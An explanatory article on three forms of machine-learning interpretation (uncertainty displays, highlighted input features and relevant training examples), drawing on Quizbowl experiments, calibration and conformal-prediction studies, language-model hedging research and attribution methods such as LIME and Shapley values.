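# Uncertainty displays, highlighted inputs and relevant examples: three forms of machine-learning interpretation and how people use them

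## What a model can show a decision-maker besides its answer

In machine learning, an interpretation is information that a system shows alongside a model's prediction to help a person understand or judge that prediction. Many researchers also call this an explanation. Three forms are common: a measure of how uncertain the prediction is, highlighting on the parts of the input that mattered most to it, and past examples that resemble the current case. *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports an experiment that added all three to a trivia game and measured how they changed the play of experts and novices.

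Such displays are usually used when a model advises and a person decides. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed experiments on this arrangement, in which the person may follow or ignore the prediction. The tasks included judging whether a defendant would be rearrested, reading chest X-rays and approving loans. Fully automating such work is often undesirable for safety, ethical and legal reasons, but people working without help can be slow and inaccurate.

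Models make mistakes, so a decision-maker has to judge case by case whether to follow them. Following the model when it is wrong is overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right is underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers that measured these errors. It uses a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. By that standard, someone who accepts every output of a highly accurate model may get good results without relying on it appropriately.

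People find this judgement hard. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Lu Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 participants solve visual puzzles alone, then showed them a model's answer and let them revise. The screen gave the model's past accuracy as roughly 76%. Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%. If the model was as accurate on these puzzles as it had been in the past, they could have expected to do much better by copying every answer.

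The advising model is often a classifier, which assigns an input to one of several classes. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the examples of a model that predicts the language of a sentence and one that predicts the species of a tree. An input feature is one of the variables the model works from, such as the number of bedrooms in a house or the presence of a certain word in an e-mail. A training example is a past case that developers used to build the model, usually with the correct answer, or label, attached. One row of data for a house-price model might record three bedrooms, two bathrooms, an age of 15 years and a price of $345,000. The price is the label and the rest are features. (That model predicts a number and not a class, but its training examples have the same structure.)

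A confidence score measures how strongly a model favours a prediction. A spam filter that outputs 0.72 estimates a 72% chance that the e-mail is spam. To calculate such a score, a linear model, one of the simplest kinds, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products, usually with a constant. It then converts the sum *z* to a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Google gives an example for a single unit of a neural network, which does the same calculation, with feature values 2, −1 and 3 and weights −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The products are −2.6, −0.6 and 1.2, which add up to −2.0, and the sigmoid converts that to about 0.12.

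Those products show why the result is low, since the first feature alone contributed −2.6. A deep neural network stacks many layers of such sums with nonlinear steps between them, so no comparably short list explains its output, and researchers have had to devise approximations. The products also don't show whether to believe a score. That depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are correct at that confidence.

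### The Congo River question

Feng and Boyd-Graber used Quizbowl, a game in which a question appears word by word, hardest clues first, and a player may buzz in at any point to answer. Each player had a computer teammate that updated its guesses every four words, but only the human could buzz in.

The teammate was a classifier built on Elasticsearch, a text-search program. Its training examples were Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions, each labeled with an answer. For a new question, it retrieved the most relevant documents, mainly by tf-idf, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in a document and rare in the whole collection. It then used the label of the best match as its guess.

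One question described a river whose central basin is called "the cuvette", whose navigable stretch begins at Kisangani, and which receives the Luapula and Lualaba Rivers. Three displays showed the player the model's confidence in its guess, the parts of the question it had used, and the past cases that supported the answer.

For the first of these the player had a ranked list of up to ten guesses, on the left of the screen. The top five were:

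| Guess | Score |
|---|---|
| Congo River | 0.1987 |
| Zambezi | 0.1121 |
| Yukon River | 0.0956 |
| Irrawaddy River | 0.0904 |
| Amazon River | 0.0864 |

The Congo River's score of 0.1987 is 0.0866 higher than the Zambezi's, which is only 0.0165 higher than the Yukon River's. According to Feng and Boyd-Graber, a large gap between the top two scores usually indicates a confident prediction, and a list of only low scores indicates an uncertain one. Each score measures how relevant training documents are to the question. The scores are easy to mistake for probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1, but they don't have to add up to 1, and 0.1987 does not mean a 20% chance that the answer is the Congo. Feng and Boyd-Graber chose not to rescale the model's scores.

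The evidence appeared below the question as snippets from the training documents that best supported the top guess. One snippet mentioned the Lualaba, the Chambeshi and a river that is "navigable downstream". Another mentioned a waterfall on the river, and then Kisangani. A player who has never heard of the cuvette can still compare these snippets with the question and judge whether they describe the same river.

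The highlights came from the same comparison. Elasticsearch can mark the words in a retrieved document that matter most to the match. The program looked for those words in the question and marked them there too. "Kisangani", "Lualaba" and "navigable" occur in both texts, so they would probably be highlighted, and a player can check whether the match rests on informative names or on filler. The player can't see how much each word counts, because a highlight is either on or off. In a tf-idf search, a rare word like "Kisangani" would ordinarily count for much more than "navigable".

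All three displays drew on a single search. The scores ranked up to ten candidates, but the snippets and highlights covered only the top guess, so a player wondering why Zambezi came second would find no explanation on the screen. The displays also gave no direct advice on whether to buzz, so the player had to judge unaided whether a match on "Kisangani" meant the answer was right. A University of Maryland news article, *Boyd-Graber, Feng Present Paper on Machine Learning Interpretability at IUI 2019* (Brachfeld, 2019), reports this as a general shortcoming of existing methods, which address what the machine predicts but not whether to trust it.

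### Where the three forms come from

Feng and Boyd-Graber called the three forms popular among researchers on interpretable machine learning. The three don't cover everything a model could show, and Feng and Boyd-Graber did not argue that they do.

Before the 2019 study, researchers had mostly worked on each form separately. Work on uncertainty covered confidence scores and the tendency of neural networks to produce scores that are too high. To highlight inputs, researchers had used the coefficients of linear classifiers, the gradients of neural networks (how much the output shifts when a feature changes slightly), and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple linear model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single input. To explain predictions by example, they had looked for training cases close to the new one in the model's internal representation,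 or had used influence functions, which estimate how much a given training case affected a prediction. The 2019 study used all three forms in one task with the same players.

Other authors divide the field differently. Lai and colleagues list seven kinds of information about a prediction, including if-then rules and written rationales. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, studies three forms, of which only highlights also appear on the quiz screen.

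### Form, method and display

An interpretation's form is the kind of information it gives. Its method is the calculation that produces that information, and its display is how the information appears, including where it is placed, how much is shown and whether it is a number or a colour. Many methods can produce the same form, and one method's output can be displayed in many ways.

*Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022), a follow-up by the same authors, shows how much the methods behind these three forms can vary. It uses the same forms in Quizbowl but changes most of the rest of the setup. It replaces the search engine with a guesser built on BERT, a neural language model. Such a network has no matched words to read off, so the paper uses a method called HotFlip to calculate a feature attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction.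 It finds similar training examples by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, here the network's internal representations of the texts.

| Form | 2019 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Raw search scores; top ten guesses, left of the question | Confidence scores from a probability distribution over answers; top five guesses, left of the question |
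| Highlighted input | Question words that the search engine had marked in the retrieved documents | Question words with a normalised attribution score above 0.15 |
| Relevant examples | Snippets of the best-matching documents, below the question | Snippets of the four most similar training examples, right of the question |

Some of the changes look cosmetic but affect what the experimenters could measure. In 2019 they could hide the guess list, so showing it gave a player both the model's ranked answers and their scores. In 2022 the top guess was always visible, so the experimenters could measure what the alternatives and their scores added to it.

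The follow-up also introduced a fourth aid, Autopilot, which recommended whether to buzz or wait. It recommended buzzing if the normalised confidence scores of the top two guesses differed by more than 0.05. The current guess turned red for "buzz" and stayed gray for "wait". Autopilot could be considered a new form because it gives advice as well as information, or another uncertainty display because its calculation uses only the confidence scores.

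These distinctions limit what any one experiment can establish. The 2019 study used one method for each form, so it compared three particular methods, each in a particular place on the screen, as well as three forms. Any benefit from its highlights is evidence about highlighting words that match retrieved text, and LIME might pick different words. Feng and Boyd-Graber acknowledged this choice and pointed out that the same interface could be used to compare several methods of a single form.

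### Faithfulness and usefulness

How good an interpretation is depends on what you want from it. Its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, and its usefulness is how much it improves the person's performance on the task. Sun calls usefulness "utility" and distinguishes both qualities from plausibility, which is whether the explanation seems coherent and understandable to people.

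An interpretation can help people without accurately describing the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that displays a heat map over a text, colouring the supposedly important words. When the model's answer is correct, the system colours random content words. When the answer is wrong, it colours random punctuation marks. Users find the coloured words more convincing than the coloured punctuation, so they accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones, and their performance improves. The heat map has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The example is extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any correlation between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right will raise users' performance in the same way.

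A display can also be accurate about the model without being useful to the person reading it. The 0.1987 beside Congo River is exactly what the model computed, but a player who doesn't know what search scores look like may get little from it.

Whether it matters more for an interpretation to be convincing or faithful to the model depends on who uses it. A quiz player who wants points can accept the fake heat map as long as the correlation lasts. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an interpretation. If the judge believes that the interpretation gives the model's reasons, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

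The 2019 study tested usefulness by measuring players' performance and left faithfulness to later work. It used a linear model partly because the important words and documents follow directly from the calculation, whereas every interpretation of a neural network is an approximation. Jacovi and Goldberg cite the study as an example of evaluation by user performance, and warn that better performance in such a setting is not evidence of faithfulness. They also want claims of built-in interpretability checked like any others. The claim is fairly easy to believe for the search-based guesser, because the highlighted words come from the match that produced the answer. The BERT guesser of 2022 gives no such direct reason to trust its highlights. A player may well score higher with them, but that wouldn't show whether the network had used those words.

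## Showing how uncertain a prediction is

The 0.1987 beside Congo River was a raw search score, and a player had no rule for turning it into a chance of being right. Neural classifiers also start from raw scores, one for each class, which can be any size and can be negative. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the total. For classes with raw scores z_1 to z_K, the probability of class *i* is

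p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose a classifier gives the Congo a raw score of 3, the Zambezi 1 and the Yukon 0. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 23.80, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. (With only two classes, softmax gives the same answer as the sigmoid of the difference between the scores.)

The formula does not ensure that these percentages match how often the model is right. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, call softmax scores heuristic notions of uncertainty at best. These scores are often too high, partly because of how developers train networks. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and it keeps shrinking as that probability approaches 1. Once a network classifies nearly all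 its training examples correctly, training can still lower the penalty by making the raw scores larger. Doubling the raw scores in the river example raises the Congo from 84% to 98% without changing the ranking. On new questions, the network then makes the same mistakes but assigns them higher probabilities.

Temperature scaling undoes some of this. After training, the developer divides every raw score by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax. With *T* = 2, the three rivers get 63%, 23% and 14%. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities, and temperatures below 1 sharpen them. The developer tries different values on labelled cases that the network did not train on and keeps the one with the lowest penalty. The accuracy of the top answer stays the same because the ranking never changes. A single number can't correct a model that is overconfident about some kinds of case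 and underconfident about others, and a temperature that suits clear photographs may be wrong for blurred ones.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 75 of them are correct. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15 percentage points. Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages such gaps over all of a model's predictions. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, give the standard formula. It sorts *n* predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin B_m, and weights each gap by the share of predictions in the bin:

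ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

If the same model also makes 300 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 186 right, the gap in that bin is 2 points. The ECE is then (100/400) × 15 + (300/400) × 2, or 5.25 points. This average is low even though the gap is 15 points among the confident predictions, which people are most likely to accept.

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested temperature scaling on seven measures of uncertainty in the answers that GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, gave to mathematics and medical questions. The average expected calibration error (ECE) fell for all seven. One measure, based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words, fell from 0.131 to 0.040. Another fell only from 0.672 to 0.434, so it remained badly calibrated. Scaling made one measure worse on one of the three question sets.

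A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the reader tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (counting ties as half). An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

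### A score, a gap, a list or a set

The same set of probabilities can be displayed in several ways. In an invented example, a model answers two quiz questions. On question A, it gives the Congo 50%, the Zambezi 45% and the Niger 5%. On question B, it gives the Congo 50% and ten other rivers 5% each.

| Display | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | Congo, 50% | Congo, 50% |
| Gap between the top two | 5 points | 45 points |
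| List of the top three | Congo 50%, Zambezi 45%, Niger 5% | Congo 50%, two others at 5% |
| Every answer above 15% | Congo, Zambezi | Congo |

The top score is the same for both questions, though a player who can rule out the Zambezi is in a much better position on A. The gap tells the questions apart, but it makes B look safe when half the probability lies elsewhere. A list gives the alternatives and has the same length however unsure the model is. The last row shows a set whose length varies, and conformal prediction is a way of choosing its cut-off so that the sets contain the true answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage. Cresswell and colleagues describe the basic procedure:

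1. Choose an acceptable error rate, such as 10%.
2. Collect labelled cases that the model did not train on, known as the calibration set. They should be like the cases the model will meet in use.
3. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high result means that the model did badly.
4. Sort the results from lowest to highest and find the threshold. With *n* cases and error rate α, it is the result at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and a 10% error rate, that is the 90th.
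5. For a new case, include every label for which 1 minus the probability is below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability above 15%.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, and whenever it does, the set contains the true label. The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated or make no sense, but a bad model produces longer sets. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that the sets from a poorly calibrated model can be formally valid but useless in practice.

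The 90% is also an average over cases. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets an example set {B, D} at the 95% level as a 95% probability that the patient has disease B or D, but the procedure guarantees only that 95% of all its sets will be right. It could do much worse on a rare disease or an unusual patient. The average is also taken over possible calibration sets. With nine calibration cases and a 10% error rate, the threshold is the highest of the nine results, and there is a 13% chance (0.8 to the ninth power) that the sets will cover less than 80% of future cases. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small.

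A set of possible labels can include the right answer when a single label misses it. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) compares the two for a model that sorts people into three diagnostic groups. For the rarest group, the single label was correct for 53 of 513 records, while the sets contained the correct label for 503. The sets averaged 1.8 labels across all groups. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the sets contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the top answer was wrong. The three labels in one breast cancer set differed on HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, and this difference suggested a further laboratory test. Neither study tested whether the sets improved clinicians' decisions.

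### Whether sets help people decide

Cresswell and colleagues tested conformal sets on people in a randomised trial with 450 participants. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. One group had no help, one saw the model's top three labels, and one saw a conformal set. The experimenters adjusted the sets to contain the right answer about as often as the three-label lists did, and told participants how often that was. The sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels, depending on the task.

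People given sets were more accurate than people given lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% with lists. Sets were shorter on average, and their length also indicated the model's uncertainty, so the trial doesn't show which of these helped. A follow-up with a less efficient procedure for building sets suggests that the shorter length accounted for at least part of the improvement. Those sets averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, fewer of them contained a single label, and accuracy on the emotion task fell to 56.9%.

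The model's top answer alone was right 67.2% of the time on that task, far more often than people who had the model's help. It was also more accurate than aided people at classifying names. But participants couldn't copy the top answer, because neither display ranked the labels or showed their scores. The trial therefore compares sets with unranked lists, and doesn't show whether sets are better than the more usual display of one answer with a percentage.

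*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included that comparison. Each of its 600 participants saw one of four displays: no prediction, the top answer with its softmax score, the top ten answers with their scores, or a conformal set. Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible categories. Four of the images were ordinary photographs, and the other twelve were heavily corrupted with artificial effects such as blur, snow or frost.

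On the ordinary photographs, sets led to lower accuracy than the lists with scores. On the corrupted ones, sets had some advantage. The reason is fairly clear from the images that the experimenters chose. In the hardest group of corrupted images, the top ten contained the true label only 20% of the time and the sets contained it 90% of the time, with an average of 91 labels each. A set that long is a poor summary, but a participant could at least find the answer in it. (Corruption breaks the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases, so the coverage was no longer guaranteed. It stayed fairly high anyway.)

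The two experiments are compatible because short sets helped when the alternative was an unranked list of three, but took information away when people could have had ranked answers with fairly reliable percentages. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes this point theoretically, arguing that the best way to use a set is not fully defined because a decision-maker who sees {B, D} doesn't know whether B is slightly or much more likely than D. More recent work has not settled the matter. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) still cites experiments from 2023 and 2024 as the evidence that sets help people, and notes a gap between progress on the methods and their practical impact.

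### Numbers, hedges and marks from language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and softmax gives a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities apply to wording, so a low one doesn't necessarily mean that a fact is in doubt. A model that consistently places a river's source in Zambia might still split the probability between "rises", "begins" and "starts". Developers also get confidence estimates by asking the model for a percentage, or by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how well they agree. They can also let the model express uncertainty in ordinary language, with phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not certain".

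Tao and colleagues compared hedges with percentages on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. They first asked crowd workers to rate the confidence that various sentences conveyed, then trained a small model on such ratings to convert hedges into numbers. The resulting ECE shows how far a model's accuracy departs from what a typical reader would infer. These are the results for four of the 2025 models, where lower is better:

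| Model | Hedges, no special instruction | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

Neither format is reliably better. Instructing the models to hedge greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4's calibration but barely improved GPT-5's. AUROC measures how well expressed confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration error does not capture. GPT-5's percentages were far too high, but they separated right from wrong answers fairly well (0.72), so a developer could make them useful by rescaling them. Its uninstructed hedges scored 0.50, which is no better than chance, so rescaling could not make them informative.

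People also disagree about what hedges mean. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably convey 30% or 70% confidence. They removed much of this disagreement from their data by keeping only the 12,762 of 50,000 ratings that lay close to the average for each confidence level. A reader's interpretation may fall well outside that range.

Duan and colleagues compared how models and people use phrases that express uncertainty. They compiled human interpretations of 115 expressions from earlier psychology studies, with an average of 336 ratings for each. They then looked for the probability for each expression that best predicted whether GPT-4o's hedged answers to science questions were correct. People read "very likely" as about 85%, but the best-fitting value for GPT-4o was 36%. For "almost certain", the figures were 92% and 68%. The best-fitting value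 for "likely" was exactly zero, which is hard to believe and may come from having few examples. The individual values are therefore less reliable than the general mismatch.

A model that uses hedges unusually could still be informative if it used them consistently, since a reader could learn that its "very likely" means about one in three. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by resampling its answer and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence, and they averaged that confidence for each hedge. For GPT-5, the averages from one set of questions differed from its confidence by 0.11 on similar questions and by 0.26 on a different kind of question.

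Gemini 3.1 Pro looked steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but small errors are easy to achieve when hedges all stand for nearly the same confidence, as its hedges did. The ranking of its hedges by confidence also changed considerably between tasks. For most of the 13 models, the ranking was much less consistent when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. A reader may learn more from whether a model hedges at all than from which hedge it uses.

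*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models the probabilities, so that they didn't have to judge their own confidence, and asked them to pick phrases describing how likely an event was and how uncertain that estimate was. (A 70% chance of flooding might rest on a great deal of evidence or very little.) The models usually picked the same phrase when asked again, but their phrases often didn't follow the order of the numbers, especially for uncertainty. Supplying summary statistics didn't solve the problem, which suggests that models have difficulty with putting numbers into words, not only with knowing how confident they are. Most of the nine models were small, though they included GPT-5.4.

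Small changes in phrasing can also affect readers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers. An impersonal phrase saying that there was uncertainty was less effective.

### How finely to divide the uncertainty

A long answer can contain a well-known fact, a shaky date and a faulty inference, so a single percentage for the whole answer doesn't show which parts are doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed uncertainty displays help. They recruited 192 people without medical jobs, nearly all with degrees, and assigned 48 to each of four displays. Everyone saw the same eight answers from GPT-4o-mini to difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could click the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

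The control group saw no uncertainty information. A second group saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, supplied by the model. A third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw each word on a red background that was darker for less probable words. Participants could hover over a word for the exact figure or raise the threshold to highlight fewer words.

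| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Claims and their relations | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Single words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Marks on single words raised agreement with the AI by about six percentage points, both when it was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). Participants therefore relied on the AI more without getting better at judging when it was right. Marking a few words in red may make the rest look verified, although the experiment didn't test this. Some participants found the marks useful for deciding what to check, and others called them visual noise.

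Participants who saw the diagram of claims checked outside sources less often. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the control group, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Their agreement with the AI stayed about the same. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself and so felt less need for an outside one. That would be worrying if the scores were wrong, since they came from the same model as the answer. In this experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so the reduced checking did no measurable harm.

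The effects may not come from granularity alone. Each level used a different uncertainty calculation and visual design, and the diagram also reorganised the answer into arguments for and against. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences as realistic because each level has its own usual methods, but the differences mean that a plainer list of scored claims might not have reduced checking.

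There is some evidence that readers don't think of doubt in single words. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 people to highlight anything doubtful in long AI-written texts. They marked words, sentences, whole passages and relations between statements. One noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 and then as first detected in 1968. The model may have given both dates a high probability, in which case word-level marks would have missed the contradiction. In a second study, 18 people checked texts more efficiently with a tool that grouped and ranked doubtful passages and suggested what to do about them than with ordinary confidence cues. The tool did much more than show uncertainty in a new way, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

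### What appropriate reliance requires

The main argument for showing uncertainty is that people can follow the model where it is probably right and use their own judgement elsewhere. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and another 100 at 60%. It gets 90 right in the first set and 60 in the second, or 150 in total. A reader working alone would get 70 right in each set, or 140 in total. If she follows the model on the first set and her own judgement on the second, she gets 160. This is called complementary performance, where a person and a model do better together than either does alone. It depends on the score being calibrated, and on the reader understanding it and having a more accurate way to answer when the model's confidence is low.

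If the scores are uncalibrated and the model reports 90% on all 200 questions, the reader follows it every time and gets 150 right, the same as if she had copied its answers without seeing the scores. A reader who is more accurate than the model can do worse by trusting the score. In the earlier example, where only 75 of 100 predictions at 90% confidence were correct, someone who would have got 80 right alone gets five fewer. Zhang and colleagues found that people did tend to over-rely on predictions in this way, even poorly calibrated ones. The scores in the medical experiment were also uncalibrated. Villavicencio and colleagues chose this to match what current systems show, and they accept that better scores might have changed people's behaviour.

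Suppose that the model is calibrated but expresses its 60% as "very likely". A reader who takes that to mean 85% follows the model on the second half and is back to 150. Percentages avoid this confusion, but people can misunderstand where a percentage comes from or what it covers. One participant in the medical experiment did not understand how the system had determined its certainty. A reader who sees a 92% coverage figure beside a long conformal set may assume that it applies to that set, but coverage for long sets could be lower. People can also give a figure too little weight. The puzzle-solvers, for example, knew the model's past accuracy and still fell far short of it.

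Finally, a low score is a reason to override the model only if the reader would do better on the same questions. If she would get only 50 of the second hundred right, overriding the model there leaves her with 140 correct answers, ten fewer than if she had copied every answer. Often she wouldn't do better, because the same cases tend to be hard for both people and models. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people without help were less accurate on the examples for which the model produced longer sets.

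The medical questions were even harder. When the AI was wrong, the control group agreed with it 52% of the time, so they did no better than chance on a yes-or-no question, even with links and a search engine. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the answers right. With better calibration, such people would have known which answers to doubt, but they would still have needed a way to find the right ones.

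People are good at recognising objects in photographs. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants without help were already more accurate than the model's top answer, and conformal sets made them more accurate still. But for some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets, people with its sets tended to do worse than people with no help.

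## Highlighting the parts of the input that mattered

The quiz program could highlight "Kisangani" because its search engine had matched that word. For most models, a program must calculate feature attribution scores and then turn them into a picture. It can get the scores from linear weights, gradients or LIME, all mentioned earlier, or from Shapley values, which come from game theory.

### Weights and gradients

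Suppose a linear model scores hotel reviews by counting words, with a weight of 0.8 for "spotless" and −0.5 for "noisy". A review uses "spotless" once and "noisy" twice, so their contributions (weight times count) are 0.8 and −1.0. "Spotless" has the larger weight, but "noisy" contributes more to this review's score. We could also measure each count relative to the average review. If reviews use "noisy" 0.5 times on average and "spotless" hardly ever, the contributions become about 0.8 for "spotless" and −0.75 for "noisy", so "spotless" matters more. Even a model whose weights are all visible therefore has several defensible attributions, depending on whether you compare a word with its absence or with its usual frequency.

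A deep network has no single weight for each word. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly and the others stay the same. For the linear function f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, the gradient is simply the pair of weights. For a network it differs from one input to the next. (A word is not a number, but a network converts each word into a list of numbers, and a program can combine the gradients for that list into one score.)

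Gradients can miss a feature that the model relied on heavily. Suppose the output rises in step with a feature until both reach 1, then stays flat. If the feature's value is 2, the gradient is zero, because a small change makes no difference. But without the feature the output would be 0. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, which represents the absence of the feature:

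attribution = (value − baseline) × average gradient between the baseline and the value

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5, or 1, which is the whole change in the output. The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the baseline. Zero is a common choice for images, but it gives every pixel with a value of zero a score of zero, however the model uses that pixel.

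Gradient maps of images are often noisy. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) explain this for a one-layer model, where a tiny change to the input can change the map a lot if the model's slope changes quickly near that input. They also found that the maps depend on how the model is trained. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes, concentrated the maps on fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it also reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% and made the maps slightly less stable relative to the model's output.

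### LIME

LIME needs no access to a model's weights or gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. For a text, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
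4. Choose a small number of words, up to a limit K, and fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which of those words are present.
5. Use the coefficients of the linear model as the scores.

The fit makes the weighted squared error as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the original model's output for copy z, g(z) is the linear model's prediction and π(z) is the weight for closeness. Implementations also differ in how they remove a word. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, describes masking the word or replacing it.

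Take a text with only two words, A and B, and a model that gives these outputs:

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| A only | 0.7 |
| B only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If all four copies count equally, the best linear fit gives A a score of 0.25 and B a score of 0.15. If each missing word halves a copy's weight, the scores become 0.27 and 0.17. The fitted model then predicts 0.89 for the full text, slightly below the true output of 0.9. Neither weighting is wrong, and LIME has no principle for choosing between them.

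Ribeiro and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will imitate it well. The parts that LIME switches on and off may also be the wrong ones for explaining a prediction. For images, LIME greys out patches, but if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no patch is responsible because the tint covers the whole image.

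### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid the arbitrary weighting. Game theorists use them to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the words and the winnings are the change in the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method known as SHAP on them. The calculation adds the words one at a time in every possible order, then averages how much each word changes the output when it joins. For the two-word text there are two orders:

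| Order | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The scores add up to 0.4, which is exactly the difference between the output with both words and the output with neither. For M features, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

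The sum covers every subset S of the other features. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which the features in S come before feature *i* and the rest come after it.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only these scores meet three conditions. First, the scores and the starting value add up to the model's output. Second, a missing feature gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's score does not fall. Lundberg and Lee also derived the weighting of the copies that makes LIME's regression produce Shapley values.

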